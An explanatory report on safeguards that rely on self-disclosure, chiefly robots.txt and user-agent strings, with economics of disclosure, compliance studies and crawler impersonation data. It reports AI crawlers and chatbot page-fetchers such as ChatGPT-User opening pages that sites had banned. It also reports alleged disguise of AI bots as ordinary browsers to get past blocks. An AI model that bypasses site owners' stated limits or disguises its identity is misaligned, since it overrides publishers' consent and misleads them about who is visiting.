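# How Well Safeguards That Depend on Voluntary Self-Disclosure Hold Up

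## What these safeguards have in common and how they can fail

A self-disclosure safeguard works only if the party it restrains truthfully identifies itself, marks its output or obeys a request. Website owners use such safeguards to ask automated programs to stay away, and legislators have written them into laws on chatbots and AI-made images. Caller ID relied on one for years, displaying whatever number the caller's equipment sent. The harm from relying on the restrained party in this way varies widely between schemes and seems to depend mostly on what that party can gain by lying.

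Web requests are a simple example of voluntary self-disclosure. When a company's crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically and in bulk, requests a page, it sends the site's server a few lines of text. One line gives the page's address. Another, the User-Agent line, gives the software's name, which is whatever the company's programmers typed. *HTTP Semantics*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, says that software "should" send a User-Agent line, a weaker requirement than "must". It discourages programmers from using another product's name. If they do so anyway, the site may assume only that the user wants the version of the page meant for that product. A crawler should also send a contact email address so that people can complain if the crawler misbehaves, but the standard advises sites not to use the address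 to decide who gets in.

Before it fetches anything else from a site, a crawler may read robots.txt, a file in which the site's owner lists the parts that crawlers should leave alone. In *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the current standard for the file, Koster, Illyes and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". The owner can set different rules for different crawlers by name, but each crawler's operator chooses its name. In the standard's sample file, a crawler called foobot may open only two addresses on the site, while one called quxbot may open everything. If foobot's operator renamed it quxbot, it could open the whole site and still appear to the owner to be following the rules.

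The site owner gets a few clues that the operator never typed. Every request comes from a network address, and programs differ in small technical details, such as the order in which they send header lines. http.dev's *user agent*, a reference page for web developers, describes checks that use these clues. But the operator's word is the only information in the request about who runs the program and what will happen to the page after it leaves the server.

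The crawler's name is a declaration, meaning a statement by a party about itself. Robots.txt is a preference signal, meaning a machine-readable request by the party that wants protection. The receiver may ignore it. A mark is a label, metadata record or watermark that somebody attaches to content to show how it was made, such as an invisible pattern that an AI company embeds in the pictures its model generates. Even if the maker is honest, anyone who handles the file on its way to the viewer can remove the mark.

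### When people volunteer the truth

Economists worked out in the early 1980s that whether people will reveal unflattering facts about themselves depends on whether anyone can check. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. Only the seller knows the number before the sale, but buyers can count the apples afterwards and enforce a guarantee, so lying is pointless. The seller may still be vague or say nothing.

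Sellers gain nothing by being vague. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six. In general, let pᵢ be the price that quality i would fetch if buyers knew it, and suppose that sellers of a better quality i and a worse quality j make the same statement. Buyers cannot tell them apart and will pay something between pⱼ and pᵢ. The better seller could earn the full pᵢ by stating the exact quality, and so stops making the shared statement. The same reasoning applies to the best of those who remain, and so on until only the worst possible seller has any reason to keep quiet. Economists call this unravelling.

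Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. As long as the buyer must take each report seriously, the salesman discloses everything relevant, because the buyer responds to any gap with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". This is encouraging for disclosure schemes, because it suggests that if a site owner treated every unidentified visitor as the worst kind of crawler, respectable crawlers would soon prove who they were.

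One of Milgrom's conditions is that the buyer must be able to "detect when the seller is concealing information". On the web that usually fails, because most human visitors have no credential to show either. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why company managers hold back information that they could release. *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises the result as showing that if some sellers do not know the quality of their own goods, sellers of bad goods can stay silent and pass for uninformed ones. Similarly, a silent bot can pass for a person, and an unlabelled AI image can pass for a photograph. The site owner cannot assume the worst about every silent visitor, since that would mean turning away human readers.

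People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple version of the disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was in line with how leniently they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. People scrolling past unlabelled pictures get hardly any such feedback.

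All of this assumes that somebody can check what the parties do say. Where nobody can, statements are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making them, and a false one looks just like a true one. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on the sender's word. In equilibrium the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies, and under their assumptions the messages become more informative as the sender's and receiver's preferences become more similar.

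A simple example shows how quickly self-disclosure becomes uninformative as the operator's interests diverge from the site owner's. Let t, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, measure how harmless a crawler is. The owner wants to grant access equal to t, while the operator wants slightly more, t + b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the access granted and the access it wants. Suppose the operator can send one of two messages, "fairly harmless" or "less harmless". For the messages to be believable, an operator exactly at the dividing line must be indifferent between them, which puts the line at t = ½ − 2b. With b = 0.1, operators of crawlers below 0.3 send "less harmless" and the rest send "fairly harmless", which gives the owner crude but useful information. Once b reaches ¼, the line is at zero, so every operator sends "fairly harmless" and the owner learns nothing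 from the message.

*The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003) is a satirical example of a safeguard that relies on disclosure by parties whose interests are completely opposed to it. It was published on 1 April 2003 as an April Fools' contribution to the series in which the IETF publishes its real standards. It notes that firewalls have trouble telling malicious packets of data from merely unusual ones, and proposes marking the difference with the one spare bit in each packet's header. Harmless packets would carry a 0, and attack programs "MUST" set the bit to 1 to indicate "evil intent". Firewalls must drop every incoming packet that has the bit set and must not drop any packet that does not. The security section warns that firewalls will not work properly if faulty components fail to set the evil bit when appropriate.

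### When hiding pays

Most real schemes sit somewhere between Grossman's apples and the evil bit. One inequality is enough to place them. A party that cares only about its expected gain will disclose when

D ≥ H − pF

Here D is what the party gains when others treat it as a declared party, H is what it gains by hiding, p is the probability that someone detects the hiding, and F is the penalty that follows detection. F can be a fine, a lawsuit, a block on all future visits, or the loss of customers who read about the hiding in the news. In this formula, the party keeps H even when caught. If it would lose H as well, the expected gain from hiding is smaller.

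Suppose a crawler's operator would get $200 worth of pages from a site under its own name and $1,000 worth by posing as a browser. If the site catches one disguised crawler in fifty, the penalty has to exceed $40,000 to make honesty the more profitable choice. If it catches half of them, the penalty only has to exceed $1,600. A scheme with heavy penalties can therefore have little effect if it has almost no means of detection. For Bellovin's attacker, D is zero because the firewall drops every honest packet, and no penalty would help because nothing in the scheme detects a dishonest one.

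Site owners often lower D themselves. The most obvious use of a declared name is to block whoever uses it, and http.dev points out that a block based only on the User-Agent line stops only the clients that identify themselves honestly. An operator who expects to be blocked has nothing to lose by changing the name. The usual fixes change different terms of the inequality. A law with fines raises F. Blocking or slowing all unidentified traffic lowers H, but it also inconveniences some human visitors. A cryptographic signature makes it easier to detect a client using someone else's name, and it may also raise D if sites give better treatment to visitors that sign.

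Grossman described another solution, for facts that are too hard to verify directly. A lawyer cannot easily prove to a client that past defeats were bad luck, but can offer to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. Everyone can see the outcome, and the offer would be expensive for a bad lawyer. An operator could do something similar by accepting liability for what its agent does on a site. The site's owner would learn more from that than from any name the agent might give, but someone would still have to establish afterwards whose agent it was.

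### Four ways to fail

- A party can ignore the rule under its own name. The crawler skips robots.txt, or reads it and takes the forbidden pages anyway. The name and the forbidden address both appear in the server's log, so this is the easiest failure to document.
- A party can lie. Impersonation means claiming the name of another, trusted party, as when an unknown scraper calls itself Googlebot, the name of Google's search crawler. Disguise means presenting automated software as an ordinary human visitor. Exposing either one takes verification, a check that does not rely on the declarer's word.
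- A party can stay silent: no name in the request, no notice on the bot's account, no label on the image. Often this breaks no rule at all, since many schemes ask for disclosure without requiring it.
- A party can redefine the rule so that it no longer applies. Koster and colleagues address their rules to crawlers, which they describe as automated clients, and their example is a search engine following links from page to page. An AI assistant that loads a single page because a person has just asked about it is a user-triggered fetcher, and its operator may say that it is closer to a browser. The argument is not obviously wrong. Accepting it still leaves the site's owner without the protection that the file used to give.

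Blocking one way of avoiding disclosure tends to push parties towards another. If a site starts blocking crawlers by name because they ignore its rules, their operators have a reason to change the names. A law against false statements still allows silence, and if the law requires disclosure, lawyers can argue over who it covers.

### Why compliance rates mislead

That movement between failures makes the record hard to interpret. The natural measure of a scheme is its compliance rate, the share of observed actions or parties that followed the rule, but this can leave out parties that hide their identity. Suppose 100 crawlers visit a site. Sixty give their own names, and 48 of these obey robots.txt. The other 40 pose as browsers and ignore it. Someone who searches the server's log for known crawler names will report 80% compliance, when the true figure is 48%. If the owner then blocks the 12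 named offenders and their operators switch to browser names, the log will show 48 named crawlers, all obedient. Measured compliance will rise to 100% even though no crawler behaves any better.

If s is the share of parties that declare themselves, c is the compliance rate among them, and h is the rate among those that hide, the overall compliance rate is sc + (1 − s)h. A log of declared names gives c, but not s or h. The value of h is probably low, because parties commonly hide to avoid the rule.

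Impersonation can skew the count the other way. When a scraper calls itself Googlebot and ignores the rules, a careless analyst attributes the violation to Google. The compliance rate also depends on whether one counts crawlers or requests. If nine obedient crawlers send 100 requests each and one disobedient crawler sends 9,100, then 90% of the crawlers complied but only 9% of the requests did, and a press release could accurately cite either figure.

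With preference signals about data, it is also hard to check whether companies comply. A user who asks a company not to track them can see whether its page sets a cookie, a small file that lets a site recognise a returning browser, but no one outside the company can see what it does with its own records afterwards.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by planting test cases themselves, so that they know how many disclosures to expect. Someone who uploads 100 AI-generated images to a platform knows that all 100 should be labeled, and someone who sets up a website that people have no reason to visit can be fairly sure that its visitors are machines. However, these tests cover only the platforms that receive the images and the crawlers that visit the site, so they miss any operator careful enough to avoid the planted cases.

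## Robots.txt: asking crawlers to stay away

Robots.txt began as a courtesy between people who wrote crawlers and people who ran websites. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed it in 1994, when a careless crawler could overload a small server. Programmers had little reason to refuse, because a search engine gains nothing from pages nobody will search for and needs websites to stay online. The file remained a custom until 2022, when Koster and three engineers at Google wrote it up as an IETF standard, RFC 9309.

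A short file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Crawl-delay: 10
```

In the first two lines, the site asks GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI's models, to stay away entirely. The slash covers the whole site because every address on it begins with one. The asterisk stands for every crawler that the file does not name. Those crawlers may open anything outside the drafts folder but should wait ten seconds between requests. The line that sets this delay is not part of RFC 9309, but some crawlers honour it by custom. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells web scraping, found a ten-second delay on nearly half of the sites that set one.

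Under the standard, a crawler with rules under its own name ignores the asterisk section. If the owner changed GPTBot's rule to cover only an image folder, GPTBot could open the drafts that other crawlers must skip. A crawler may open anything if the server reports that it has no robots.txt, but must stay away entirely if the server fails while answering the request for the file.

Most sites have a robots.txt file, but far fewer use it to restrict AI companies' crawlers. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found a file on 94% of 12 million sites in July 2025, while almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had rules for OpenAI's GPTBot. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare scans, reports that the share of files banning GPTBot rose from 12.8% on 5 October 2026 to 21.5% on 30 November. Many news and magazine publishers banned it much earlier. TollBit's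 *State of the Bots* (2025) reports that 73% of a group of its partner sites, mostly publishers, had done so by June 2025.

Individuals often do not know that the file exists. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Once they learned what it did, 75% wanted to ban AI crawlers. The website host Squarespace lets customers do this with one button, but only 17% of the 293 artists' sites that Liu and colleagues checked there had it switched on. Squarespace promises beside the button that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", but the button only edits robots.txt.

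### How often crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied 40 days of server logs from 36 websites at their university, in which 130 bots identified themselves by name. On one site, they also tested four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each: a baseline, one that specified a delay between requests, one that limited bots to a single directory, and one that banned them from the whole site.

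Average compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.618 for the delay, 0.314 for the single directory and 0.261 for the full ban. One would expect this order if operators weigh what they lose by complying, since a delay only slows a crawler while a full ban denies it every page. Of the 47 bots that Kim and colleagues assessed under the ban, 15 never fetched robots.txt, so they could not have been following its rules.

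The score is roughly the share of a bot's requests that complied with the rule. For the delay, Kim and colleagues measured the time between visits and counted a lone visit as compliant, which raises the score. Under the full ban, only a request for robots.txt itself complies, so a bot that reads the file once and then takes three pages scores 0.25, while one that reads the file and leaves would score 1. But Kim and colleagues excluded bots with fewer than five visits, and a bot that obeys the ban would not need to return five times. The 0.261 average therefore probably omits some of the most compliant bots, and the true gap between the delay and the ban may be smaller than it looks.

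This count, like any count of declared names, misses most anonymous scrapers, which biases the results in the other direction. Many AI developers now rent headless browsers, ordinary browsers that a program controls without a screen. TollBit reports that these often identify themselves as Chrome and look like human visitors in a site's logs.

Liu and colleagues found much better behaviour among the large AI companies. They built two small websites, one banning all crawlers and the other banning each AI crawler by name, and recorded visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven obeyed the bans: OpenAI's GPTBot and search crawler, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, the crawlers of Amazon, Apple and Meta, and CCBot, which belongs to the non-profit web archive Common Crawl. Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched robots.txt but still downloaded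 the pages. ByteDance had never promised to obey the file. ChatGPT-User, which opens pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, visited once without reading robots.txt, and the researchers could not explain why.

In November 2024, Liu and colleagues also tested assistants by asking them to open a page on the sites that banned crawlers. The built-in assistants of ChatGPT and Meta refused. The researchers traced the apps that other developers had put in ChatGPT's store to 23 separate crawlers, and only one of these obeyed robots.txt. Another tried to read the file but had a bug, one usually skipped it, and 20 never fetched it.

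The two papers' findings can be reconciled by looking at which crawlers each studied. The seven crawlers that obeyed robots.txt in Liu and colleagues' study mostly belong to famous companies with lawyers, publishing partners and journalists watching them. Kim and colleagues counted every kind of bot that gave a name, and most of those are obscure. The 23 app crawlers are also obscure, and they behaved similarly. Concern for reputation seems to largely take the place of enforcement, but only for operators that have a reputation to protect.

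The papers disagree on what Perplexity, an AI search company, had promised. Liu and colleagues list its crawler as one whose operator claims to respect robots.txt, but Kim and colleagues do not. This is probably because Perplexity runs two bots with different policies. Cui, Zha and colleagues report in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* that the company promised that PerplexityBot, which builds its search index, would obey robots.txt, but made no such promise about Perplexity-User, which opens pages in response to a user's request.

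A company whose crawler obeys robots.txt can still end up with a blocked page in its training data, because it can get the page from someone else. AI training sets routinely include text from Common Crawl's archive, which is collected by a crawler called CCBot. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a site's robots.txt set different rules for an AI company's own crawler and for CCBot. They also tested AI models on 2,622 sentences from websites and found that closed models had memorised 382 of them, including near-verbatim passages from news sites that had banned the companies' crawlers. This does not prove that any crawler broke a rule, because the models could have learned the text from an archive, a copy on another site, or a crawl before the ban.

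### TollBit's bypass figures

The most widely quoted figures come from TollBit, which sells publishers a paywall that charges bots for access and so benefits from evidence that robots.txt is failing. The figures cover only TollBit's customers, about 400 sites in mid-2025 according to *AI bots appear to be replacing human traffic on publisher websites* (Buttle, 2025). The figures below come from TollBit's own reports up to mid-2025, and the later ones come from Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* (2026).

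| Period | Figure | What TollBit counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 3.3% | AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | TollBit |
| January–March 2025 | 12.9% | "Share of bots" ignoring the file | TollBit |
| April–June 2025 | 13.26% | AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt | TollBit |
| October–December 2025 | 30% | AI bot scrapes that bypassed robots.txt | Digiday |
| January–June 2026 | about 15% | Identified AI page-fetchers that reached banned pages on European sites | Search Engine Journal |

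Press accounts have given both 13% and 30% for late 2025. The 13% matches TollBit's figure for the second quarter of 2025, so it is probably an old number that reporters reused. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* and Digiday both give about 30% for the final months. The apparent fall to 15% in 2026 is weak evidence of a real decline, because that figure covers one region and one type of bot, and seems to count fetchers, whereas the earlier figure counted requests.

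TollBit calculates these figures by dividing violations by all requests, including requests for pages that nobody had put off limits. To measure compliance in the ordinary sense, it would have to divide by the number of times a bot met a ban. Suppose a bot never reads robots.txt and picks pages at random. If bans cover 10% of those pages, its bypass rate is 10%. If publishers extend their bans to 30%, its bypass rate triples, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

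New bans probably account for some of the rise, since publishers kept adding bots to their files in 2025, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. TollBit notes that most publishers had already banned the best-known bots before 2025, and the rate still quadrupled between late 2024 and mid-2025. Page-fetching for chatbots also grew quickly over this period, while Digiday reports that training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025. A shift towards bots that obey less often would raise the overall rate even if no individual bot changed its behaviour.

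The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Only 9% of European sites in TollBit's data ban Claude-User, Anthropic's page-fetcher, compared with 26% in North America. As PPC Land (2026) points out, a bot that few sites have banned has few chances to break a ban. ChatGPT-User has had many, because more sites ban it than any other page-fetcher. In the first half of 2026, it opened banned pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it. Bytespider and YouBot, from the search company You.com, did about as badly on the sites that named them.

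### Pages fetched because a person asked

OpenAI answers these figures by saying that the rule no longer covers ChatGPT-User. For a long time, OpenAI promised in its documentation that the bot would obey robots.txt. The bot did so in Liu and colleagues' November 2024 test, but Cui and colleagues later reported that it had opened banned pages on their own server while the promise was still in the documentation. According to PPC Land, OpenAI removed the promise on 9 December 2025. OpenAI now writes that robots.txt rules "may not apply" because a user initiates the visit.

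Digiday reports that in the last quarter of 2025, 42% of ChatGPT-User's scrapes took content from sites that had explicitly banned it. OpenAI changed its documentation only after 69 of that quarter's 92 days had passed. The change seems to have brought the policy into line with what ChatGPT-User was already doing.

Other companies disagree about the exemption. Perplexity claims it for Perplexity-User. On 20 March 2026, Google added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers, which it says generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic, by contrast, stated in February 2026 that all three of its bots, including Claude-User, obey the file. TollBit's tests in 2025 had already recorded Claude-User reading robots.txt before it opened a page. PPC Land reports that IAB Australia, a trade body for online advertising, considered this disagreement in its July 2026 guidance and concluded that robots.txt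 is not a reliable control for agents that fetch pages live.

Browsers have never read robots.txt, so when someone types an address into Chrome, it opens the page whatever the file contains. The argument for the exemption is that the same should apply when that person asks an assistant to open the page. On this view, the owner published the page for people to read, and a ban on ChatGPT-User lets the owner decide which software they may read it with. This argument is persuasive when the user has pasted in a link.

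But people mostly ask chatbots questions, and the chatbot decides which pages to open. The user may never see those pages. In the second quarter of 2025, TollBit counted 135 page fetches by AI applications for every person who clicked through to a site. A publisher that relies on advertising pays to serve all 135 fetches but can show adverts only to the person who clicks through.

Chatbots also sometimes reuse a page fetched for one user to answer others. TollBit built a page whose text changed every second and asked several chatbots to read it from different accounts. ChatGPT gave different users the same stored text for about 30 minutes, and Claude was still repeating its first copy after 16 days. Reuse like this starts to make the original visit look more like a search engine building an index, which is the standard's example of crawling, than like a person opening a browser.

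A narrower exemption could cover only pages the user had named, but site owners would still struggle to police it. The claim that a person asked for a page is another declaration by the operator, and a site cannot check it from the request. An operator that wanted many pages could also generate the questions itself.

### What legal weight the file has

US copyright law prohibits circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had done this by ignoring robots.txt. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed that claim, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. His reasoning is consistent with the robots.txt standard, under which the rules are not a form of access authorisation. Stein did not decide whether copying the pages infringed copyright.

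An earlier ruling had gone the other way on unusual facts. In *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), a federal court in Pennsylvania accepted that robots.txt had worked as an access control for old pages in the Internet Archive. The Archive had programmed its own software to enforce robots.txt by withholding pages from the public when a site used the file to request this. The court declined to say that robots.txt would always qualify as an access control.

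European law gives robots.txt more force. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, companies may copy publicly available works for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, in machine-readable form if the work is online. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the copyright duties in the EU's AI Act, and they can be fined for breaching those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

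That commitment concerns crawlers that gather material for data mining and for training models. It does not clearly cover assistants that fetch a page to answer a question, though these fetchers cause much of the current trouble. European law therefore puts the most pressure on the training crawlers of large companies, most of which already obeyed robots.txt in Liu and colleagues' tests.

New York's legislature passed a Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, aimed at disguised bots, in 2026. In early August, TollBit reported that the governor had not yet signed it and that members of Congress had a bill with similar aims.

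### What blocking costs publishers

Publishers that ban AI crawlers may also lose human readers. According to PPC Land, a study by researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School, revised in April 2026, found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of banning AI crawlers through robots.txt. The loss appeared in data from a panel of human web users, so the drop in bot traffic doesn't fully explain it.

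It is unclear how a ban could have this effect. AI applications supplied only 0.102% of the visitors referred to TollBit's partner sites in the second quarter of 2025, so losing all of them would not come close to causing a 7% fall. Perhaps people read about a publisher in a chatbot's answer and then go to its site by another route, or perhaps the publishers that banned crawlers would have lost more traffic than the rest anyway. The second possibility would make the ban look more harmful than it is.

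The effect of a ban also depends on which bot it names. OpenAI treats a ban on OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler, as binding, but says a site must admit that crawler to appear in ChatGPT's search answers. A ban on ChatGPT-User, its page-fetcher, "may not apply". Search Engine Journal notes that a publisher that bans both gives up its place in the search answers and may still have its pages fetched by ChatGPT-User.

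Site owners who no longer want to rely on robots.txt can block crawlers by refusing to send them pages. Liu and colleagues estimate that 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites were blocking Anthropic's crawlers in October 2024, and that only 2% of those sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt. Cloudflare has since begun to block some AI bots by default for new customers. Blocking works even on crawlers that ignore robots.txt, but only if they can be recognised. In 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of posing as Chrome after sites had blocked its named bots.

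It also cannot replace robots.txt for Google and Apple. Google uses the same crawler to collect pages for its search engine and for AI training, so a site that blocks Googlebot disappears from Google's search results. An owner who wants to stay in the results but out of the training data has to add a rule for "Google-Extended", a name that exists only for use in robots.txt. Because no crawler visits under that name, the owner cannot check the site's logs to see whether Google has followed the rule, and has to trust that it has. Apple has a similar arrangement.

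## User-agent strings: names that anyone can type

Robots.txt and many of the blocks that site owners use in its place depend on the name in a request's user-agent string. False names have been normal there since the mid-1990s, when browser makers began using them to get better web pages for their users.

### How browsers came to call themselves Mozilla

*UA gotta be kidding* (Kardell, 2022) lists the purposes that the web's 1996 standard gave for the user-agent string: gathering statistics, tracing software that broke the protocol, and adapting pages to a browser's limitations. Adapting pages soon gave browser makers a reason to lie. The early browser Mosaic sent the name NCSA_Mosaic, while its rival Netscape sent its nickname, Mozilla. Netscape, unlike Mosaic, could show frames, which split a page into separate panes. According to WebAIM's *History of the browser user-agent string*, site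 owners began sending pages with frames to browsers that called themselves Mozilla and plainer pages to the rest.

Microsoft's Internet Explorer originally used its own name in its user-agent string. It later gained support for frames, but sites still sent it the plain pages because their owners were slow to update their rules. Microsoft then changed the string to "Mozilla/1.22 (compatible; MSIE 2.0)", followed by the version of Windows. The opening name was false, but anyone who read the text in brackets could still identify the browser from the letters MSIE.

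Later browsers copied whichever name was getting the best pages. When Google released Chrome in 2008, its string contained traces of four other browsers. Without version numbers and system details, it read:

```
Mozilla (Windows) AppleWebKit (KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome Safari
```

hsivonen.fi's *Browser Sniffing History in the Chrome UA String* explains each part. "Mozilla" stopped site owners from telling users to upgrade to Netscape. "Like Gecko" slipped in the name of Firefox's page-drawing engine, so that servers would not treat Chrome as an outdated browser. Chrome's engine came from Apple's WebKit, which had itself grown out of an older engine called KHTML. "Safari" was for site owners who looked for Apple's browser by name and didn't know to look for its engine.

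Site owners wanted visitors to see the best page their browser could display, and the false name usually achieved that. Nobody was using it to get anything the owners wanted to withhold. Browser makers still had a reason to lie, because a new browser that identified itself honestly got a worse page, and there was no penalty for lying.

The string still became less informative. Kardell writes that until recently almost everyone counted Samsung's mobile browser as Chrome, although it was the third most popular mobile browser in the world. Some browsers send a different string to sites where the usual one causes problems. Crawlers also use browser names, and the string of Anthropic's ClaudeBot begins with "Mozilla/5.0". A false name in the string is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and a site that wants to know who is visiting has to look elsewhere in the request.

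### Checking the name against the address

The request's network address is the most useful thing to check. It is much harder to fake than the user-agent string, because the server has to send the page back to that address.

Google (2006) recommended a check that uses two lookups in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses. The first, a reverse lookup, finds the name listed for the visitor's address. For 66.249.66.1, that name is crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com. An impostor could also show a name ending in googlebot.com, because whoever controls an address decides what name a reverse lookup returns. The second lookup therefore finds the address listed for that name, which only Google can set because it owns googlebot.com. If this matches the original address, the visitor is the real Googlebot.

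Large sites usually find it quicker to check a visitor's address against a published list. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Amazon all publish the address ranges their crawlers use, but a site has to keep its copy of each list current. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google began refreshing its lists daily instead of weekly in March 2025, and that Apple added 4,656 addresses to its list in a single update in August 2026 without announcing it. A site with the old copy would have been missing two thirds of Apple's addresses and might have blocked the real crawler as a fake.

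Passing either check shows whose machines sent the request, but someone else may have asked for the page. Google warns that some addresses in its lists carry requests from other companies' websites, which run on its cloud service and fetch pages for their users.

Both checks catch impersonation, because an impostor names a company whose addresses the site can look up. They don't catch a bot disguised as an ordinary browser such as Chrome, because Chrome runs on billions of people's own devices and no one could list all their addresses.

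### Impersonation: how many crawlers are fake

For *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025), HUMAN Security spent two weeks in July 2025 checking requests that reached its customers under the names of 16 AI crawlers. It classed 5.7% of them, more than 2 million a day, as fake. For requests under the name of ChatGPT's page-fetcher, ChatGPT-User, the rate was about one in six. HUMAN Security suggests that impostors favour the names of page-fetchers because many sites let these bots in unchallenged.

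Nearly all the fake ChatGPT-User requests came from Microsoft's cloud network, which the real ChatGPT-User also uses. Anyone can rent a machine there, so a site that checks only which company's network a request came from would admit most of the fakes. HUMAN Security also found many requests from addresses just outside OpenAI's published ranges, which it treats as a deliberate trick. Some of these may have been real visits, because the three addresses it gives as examples all end in zero, as addresses do when a logging system blanks the last part for privacy. Blanking probably doesn't explain most of the fakes, because they held steady at about 2 million a day while genuine traffic rose and fell.

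DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) gives much lower rates. In early 2026, DataDome counted 16.4 million fake requests in the name of Meta-ExternalAgent, which gathers training data for Meta, and 7.9 million in the name of ChatGPT-User. Its network handled 7.9 billion AI agent requests in January and February. PerplexityBot had the highest share of fakes, at nearly 2.4%, so the share for ChatGPT-User must have been lower. HUMAN Security had put ChatGPT-User's share at 16.5% seven months earlier. The two companies have different customers, and it is hard to tell whether fakes became rarer or DataDome counts them more strictly. Both companies sell bot detection, so they benefit when site owners worry about impostors.

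DataDome also sent requests under an AI assistant's name to 698,214 popular websites. PPC Land reports that 79.7% of the sites neither blocked nor challenged the fake requests. That figure would include any site that lets everyone in, and the owner of such a site loses nothing by not checking names. The danger is to sites that give named crawlers something they refuse to other visitors, and DataDome's published results do not show how many of the 698,214 do that. Its conclusion that a fake name is "effectively a free pass" on most sites is therefore too strong.

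GreyNoise's *Threat actors posing as AI crawlers* (2026) describes scanners that used the names of 13 AI crawlers to request files where careless administrators leave passwords and access keys. GreyNoise, a security company that records scanning across the internet, traced six of the names to the same 824 addresses between 28 July and 23 August 2026. Those six belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. GreyNoise could see only the requests, so it does not know whether any site returned a password.

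The fake ClaudeBot's string matched the real one exactly, but none of the 824 addresses appeared in any of the four companies' lists. The scanners also never requested robots.txt under any of the six names, while the real ClaudeBot requested it more often than any other file. In more than 263,000 sessions, the scanners called themselves Google-Extended, a name no real crawler uses.

The same scanning software had used more than 1,500 other user-agent strings in the previous 90 days, most of which belonged to ordinary browsers. Whoever ran it seems to have switched freely between impersonation and disguise.

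On a small site, fake bot visits can outnumber genuine ones. In Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake*, the consultant Duane Forrester checked two weeks of logs from a new website that nobody had advertised. Of 33 visits under AI assistants' names, 27 came from addresses outside the published lists, as did 692 of 799 visits under Googlebot's name. These rates are probably so far above HUMAN Security's because scanners try obscure sites about as readily as famous ones, while real crawlers and readers do not. If every site got 50 fake requests a day under a crawler's name, they would make up 83% of the crawler's apparent traffic on a site with 10 genuine requests a day, but only 0.5% on a site with 10,000.

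Forrester also found visitors whose identity the usual checks could not settle. Twenty requests claimed to come from Common Crawl's CCBot, but none of their addresses was on Common Crawl's list. Sixteen of the addresses had no reverse lookup record, which proves nothing. Forrester searched Common Crawl's archive for the site, did not find it, and traced all 20 addresses to cheap hosting companies. That was enough to call the requests fake, but it took far more work than most owners would put into 20 requests. Forrester did not decide whether the requests claiming to come from Perplexity's crawler were genuine. Of those 36 requests, 24 failed the address check, but Perplexity had been accused of using addresses outside its list, so some of the failures may have been genuine visits.

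### Disguise: bots that look like people

Companies now sell disguised access to websites. TollBit analysed nearly 40 scraping vendors for *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) and ran some of their products against its own server. All the scrapers it tested presented themselves as ordinary browsers, and none read robots.txt. Some also retrieved the full text of articles behind publishers' paywalls.

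The services charge up to $22.50 for 1,000 pages, or about two cents a page. Part of that pays for convenience, but the price gives a rough idea of what hiding is worth to customers.

Cloudflare made the best-known accusation of disguise in August 2025, against Perplexity. Cloudflare carries traffic for millions of websites and sells them tools for blocking bots. Some of its customers had banned Perplexity's two named bots in robots.txt and also blocked them, but found that Perplexity could still access their pages.

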